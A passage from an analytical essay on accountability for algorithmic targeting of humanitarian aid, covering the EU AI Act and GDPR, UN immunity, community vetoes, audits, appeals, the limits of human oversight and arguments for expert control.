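| To whom | A court | The validation committee and the donor | Jordan's government and the Bank's board |
| By what standard | The right to private life | Red Cross rules and the approved plan | National rules, financing terms and Bank policy |
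| Strongest likely consequence | A ban | Loss of access to the emergency fund | Loss of financing |
| What affected people could do | Go to court with help from civil society groups | Help to choose early actions and give feedback | Complain to the agency or the Bank |

In Jordan and the Philippines, the strongest consequence was the loss of money meant for the programme's intended recipients. A donor that cuts off funding because a model is unfair punishes the agency but may hurt the recipients more. A better sanction would make the agency correct the list at its own expense or replace the managers responsible, while payments continue.

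### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act puts some allocation systems in its high-risk category. Point 5(a) of Annex III covers systems intended for use by public authorities, or on their behalf, to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Developers of these systems have to manage risks, check the quality of their data and make human oversight possible. Authorities that use them have to keep records, tell applicants that such a system is in use, and assign trained people with the power to intervene.

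These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but not if they profile individuals. An authority therefore could not avoid these duties just by calling a ranking of named applicants preparatory.

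The Act gives little protection to people outside the EU. It covers non-European users of AI if the system's output is used inside the EU, so it does not apply to Jordan's National Aid Fund, which uses its ranking in Jordan. It is less clear whether the Act would apply to a European government agency that used such a system to select families in Bangladesh. The Act applies to organisations in the EU that use AI, but the benefits its preamble describes, such as social security and housing assistance, are mostly ones that states provide at home. Even if the Act did apply, the families would probably have no right under it to an explanation, because its provisions on affected people refer to those located in the EU.

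Independent charities are mostly outside point 5(a) too. As Nowak notes, a charity that uses a tool for its own programme is clearly covered only when it acts on behalf of a public authority. Running a government's benefit scheme under contract would probably meet that condition, but receiving a general government grant probably would not. The Philippine model would also fall outside point 5(a), even though its developers work in The Hague, because it ranks municipalities and does not judge whether individual people are eligible.

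The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to organisations established in the EU even when they process data about people elsewhere, so a Dutch charity that scores households in Bangladesh has to comply with it. The law restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. The restriction could therefore apply to a charity whose staff almost always follow the computer's ranking, even if a person formally approves each payment.

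### UN immunity and the complaint routes that remain

United Nations agencies deliver much of the world's emergency aid, and national courts usually cannot hear claims against them. Under a 1946 treaty, the UN is immune from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives its immunity. The World Food Programme and the UN refugee agency share this protection, which is meant to stop governments from using their courts to control or harass an international organisation. Without it, a government at war with part of its population could sue an agency for feeding people on the opposing side.

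The same treaty requires the UN to provide another way of settling private claims, but people affected by its operations may be unable to enforce that duty. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. The UN rejected the victims' claims for compensation in 2013, and American courts dismissed a lawsuit because the UN had immunity. In December 2016 the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, apologised for the UN's role. No court examined the merits of the Haitian families' case, although it was much stronger than that of someone whom a model had ranked slightly too low.

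The European Court of Human Rights also upheld the UN's immunity in 2013, in a case brought by relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica. It ruled that the Netherlands could grant this immunity even though the relatives had no other way to pursue a claim against the UN.

The World Bank's legal position is slightly different. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* that some international organisations have only the limited immunity of foreign governments, which can be sued over certain commercial activities. The claimants, from a fishing community in India, said a power plant financed by a member of the World Bank Group had damaged their environment. They later lost because the conduct they complained of took place mainly in India. A family in Jordan would probably face the same obstacle.

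Recipients can still complain to the agency. The World Food Programme runs hotlines and help desks, and its inspectors investigate fraud and abuse by staff. Member states supervise the programme through an executive board. People who believe a World Bank project has harmed them can ask the Bank's Inspection Panel to check whether the Bank followed its own policies. The panel is independent of the Bank's management, but it reports to the Bank's board and cannot order compensation or overrule a borrowing government.

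These routes can correct individual mistakes and sometimes expose larger ones, but the organisation or its member states usually decide what happens next. Coppi (2026), in *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI*, found after 70 interviews that most aid organisations had not defined what recourse people would have if an algorithmic system harmed them. Some interviewees said the sector had recorded no concrete harm from AI, while others said nobody was systematically looking for it.

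### Consultation and vetoes

The most common proposal is to consult the affected population, which can prevent practical mistakes. Ragnet (2024), in *The Democratic Deficit in AI Humanitarian Systems*, describes how the World Food Programme used fingerprints to identify refugees at Bidi Bidi, a settlement in Uganda. The scanners had trouble with elderly people and with hands worn by manual work, so some refugees did not get food. Ragnet suggests that consultation might have revealed the problem earlier, which is plausible because residents would have known whose hands were worn.

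Consultation is less useful when people object to the system's purpose or its rules. In *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence*, a comment from the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, Vinck and Pham (2026) argue that workshops are not enough if outsiders still choose the model, the supplier and the acceptable level of risk. They also warn that refugees can seldom refuse to give their data when they must register to get help. They base their conclusion on a short review of other research, not on a trial comparing consultation with shared control. But it fits the Philippine case, where the local Red Cross had not fully adopted the model after design sessions and field missions. The organization's limited digital capacity and the sporadic involvement of local people had held back adoption.

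Ragnet proposes local committees that could modify or reject an AI system. Bovens counts a veto among the consequences a forum can impose, while Grant and Keohane class vetoes as checks and balances because they stop an action in advance rather than judge it afterwards. Prevention may matter more to a family than a later apology. But a committee that can veto a model before launch also needs the power to review it later, since many errors will appear only after people have been paid.

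A veto is also of little use if the alternative is no aid. Suppose a donor offers $5 million on condition that the agency uses a phone-based model. A village committee that objects to the model has to choose between an unfair list and no aid, and will probably accept the list. The committee would have a real choice if the donor agreed in advance to fund another method. The extra cost can be modest. In the programme that Aiken and colleagues modelled in Bangladesh, a proxy means test was more accurate than the phone model and would have cost $131,300 more, or 2.6 per cent of a $5 million budget.

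Someone would still have to choose the committee. Members from the largest group in a camp might veto a model because it directed money to a minority. Requiring the programme to switch to its agreed alternative after a veto, rather than to the committee's own list, would reduce this danger and stop members from using the veto to put their relatives on the list.

### Audits and procurement

An audit could check whether a model excludes some groups more often than others. It creates accountability only if someone has to respond to the findings. Otherwise, an agency can commission an audit, publish it and continue as before.

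Many of the experts Coppi interviewed doubted that separate AI audits would work, because much of the software enters organisations without a formal decision to adopt AI. Suppliers add AI features to products that organisations already use. In Ireland, the Department of Justice acquired Microsoft's Copilot chatbot as part of a larger contract for cloud services, so it ran no separate procurement process. The minister said staff had tested Copilot first. When outside experts repeated the test, most of the answers were wrong or misleading.

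A system can also change after an audit. Access Now's *Buyer beware* (2026), which summarises Coppi's report, describes an American charity whose chatbot gave users harmful answers after a product update switched on AI features the charity had not expected. An auditor who approved the earlier version would have given the charity false confidence. Agencies would need to repeat at least a small set of tests after every significant update and keep the power to switch the system off.

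An agency has some leverage in procurement because it can refuse to buy from a supplier that does not accept its conditions. The contract could require access for auditors, notice of changes, and records that let the agency reconstruct a decision. Coppi suggests rejecting unsuitable products before comparing prices, as EU guidance already recommends for environmental standards. But he concludes that procurement cannot replace law, because aid organisations are much weaker than the large technology companies they buy from. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 humanitarian workers in which 69 per cent said they relied on commercial AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many use personal accounts, which their organisations' contracts do not cover.

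Another weakness of contracts is that only the agency and the supplier are parties, so a family that loses its payment usually cannot enforce the terms. If the agency chooses not to sue, perhaps because it depends on the supplier's other products, the terms will have little effect. Donors could help by requiring the same terms in every grant, which would make it harder for a supplier to refuse them when one small charity asks. Access Now also encourages local groups to audit proposed systems themselves, but they would need money, technical help and a right of access.

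### Appeal to a person

An appeal lets someone challenge a particular decision, so it can correct errors that an audit of average results would miss. Vinck and Pham argue that no AI system should determine access to aid unless people have a meaningful appeal and staff have clear authority to reverse the result. Reviewers also need to understand the system's limits and see records of its inputs and outputs.

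GiveDirectly's programme in Bangladesh left out about 84,000 households. Checking each exclusion for ten minutes would take 14,000 hours, or nearly eight years of one person's working time. If 5 per cent of the households appealed, reviewing those 4,200 cases at the same pace would take 700 hours.

If the phone model's exclusion error of 68 per cent held across the whole study area and the people who appealed were typical of those left out, about 18 per cent of the appeals, or 760, would come from households that should have been chosen. Paying each of them $300 would cost about $227,000, or 3.4 per cent of the programme's payments. An agency could set this money aside before the first payment. Otherwise, it would have to reject valid appeals or take money back from families it had already paid.

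The real figures would probably be less convenient. Ten minutes may not be long enough to judge how poor a household is, and a family with no phone or little education may never appeal. The agency should also check a random sample of people who did not appeal. If it finds many errors in their cases, the appeal system is mostly helping those who know how to use it.

### When human oversight fails

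Rules for government algorithms often require a person to review the computer's recommendation. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. Reviewers may defer to a wrong recommendation or override a correct one. The policy can then make a faulty system look safe, and officials can blame the reviewer for errors that the designers caused.

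An earlier study by Green and Yiling Chen, published in 2019, supports this concern. They asked people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's estimate made worse predictions than the algorithm did alone. They could not accurately judge how good their own predictions or the algorithm's were. They also responded to the estimates differently depending on the defendant's race, in ways that tended to raise the predicted risk for Black defendants. The participants were not judges or aid workers, so professionals might do better.

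Some evidence suggests that people can recognize when an algorithm is wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, after a technical fault produced some incorrect risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the computer when its score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about each family, which the participants in Green and Chen's experiment mostly lacked.

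Nowak's rule that software may queue applicants but not reject them runs into the same problem unless reviewers have information besides the score, such as a neighbour's account of the family or the results of a recent visit. An agency could test its reviewers by placing a few deliberately wrong rankings in the queue and counting how many they correct. Green similarly argues that agencies should have to show that their oversight works before they deploy an algorithm, instead of assuming that a person's presence is enough.

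### The case for expert control

Some critics think that giving more people control over AI would make these problems worse. Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher, makes this case in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022). He objects to proposals for broader and deeper public participation in decisions about AI, on five grounds:

1. Many uses of AI do not exercise the kind of power that requires democratic approval.
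2. Existing parliaments, courts and public agencies already govern much of what AI systems do, so new forms of participation may duplicate their work.
3. Participation takes time and money, and people with more of both will have more influence.
4. The public can overlook important moral problems, or make unjust choices of its own.
5. Participation may not be the right remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it.

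He recommends improving the quality of democratic and administrative institutions instead of adding more meetings about AI.

Several of these objections apply to aid. A day on a committee is a greater sacrifice for a poor farmer than for an agency's employee, so the poorest people may be the least able to attend. Residents may not know how to test a flood model. In an emergency, a long consultation might also lead to deaths. Ragnet replies that a system which excludes people can cause harm of its own, but this is a stronger argument for preparing rules before a disaster than for consulting people during one.

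There is also a principled argument for letting experts decide. In one version of the delegation model, which Grant and Keohane call the *trustee* model, officials use their own judgement and do not have to follow the wishes of the people who appointed them. They can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within their authority and served the purpose of their office. A relief official could then send food to a despised minority even if the donor and most residents objected, which a committee that had to please either group might not do.

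More accountability can make officials less willing to help. Van den Homberg and colleagues report that Philippine government agencies were reluctant to adopt forecast-based payments because they would have to answer publicly if something went wrong. The Red Cross avoided part of this problem by agreeing in advance not to penalise false alarms.

These arguments better support expert control over technical matters, such as which rainfall model to use, than over the choice of whom to help. Experts can measure how many poor households a method misses, but their training doesn't equip them to decide whether a widow should come before a large family. Someone must also be able to remove a trustee who abuses her position. If only the donor can do that, the recipients depend on the donor to notice the abuse and care about it.

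Himmelreich's objection about duplication is strongest in a country with working courts and elections, such as the Netherlands, where civil society groups used existing law to stop SyRI. It is weakest in a refugee settlement run by a UN agency, where residents usually cannot vote in the host country or the donor's, and cannot sue the agency or get food from another provider. A local committee with the power to correct the list would not duplicate anything they already have.
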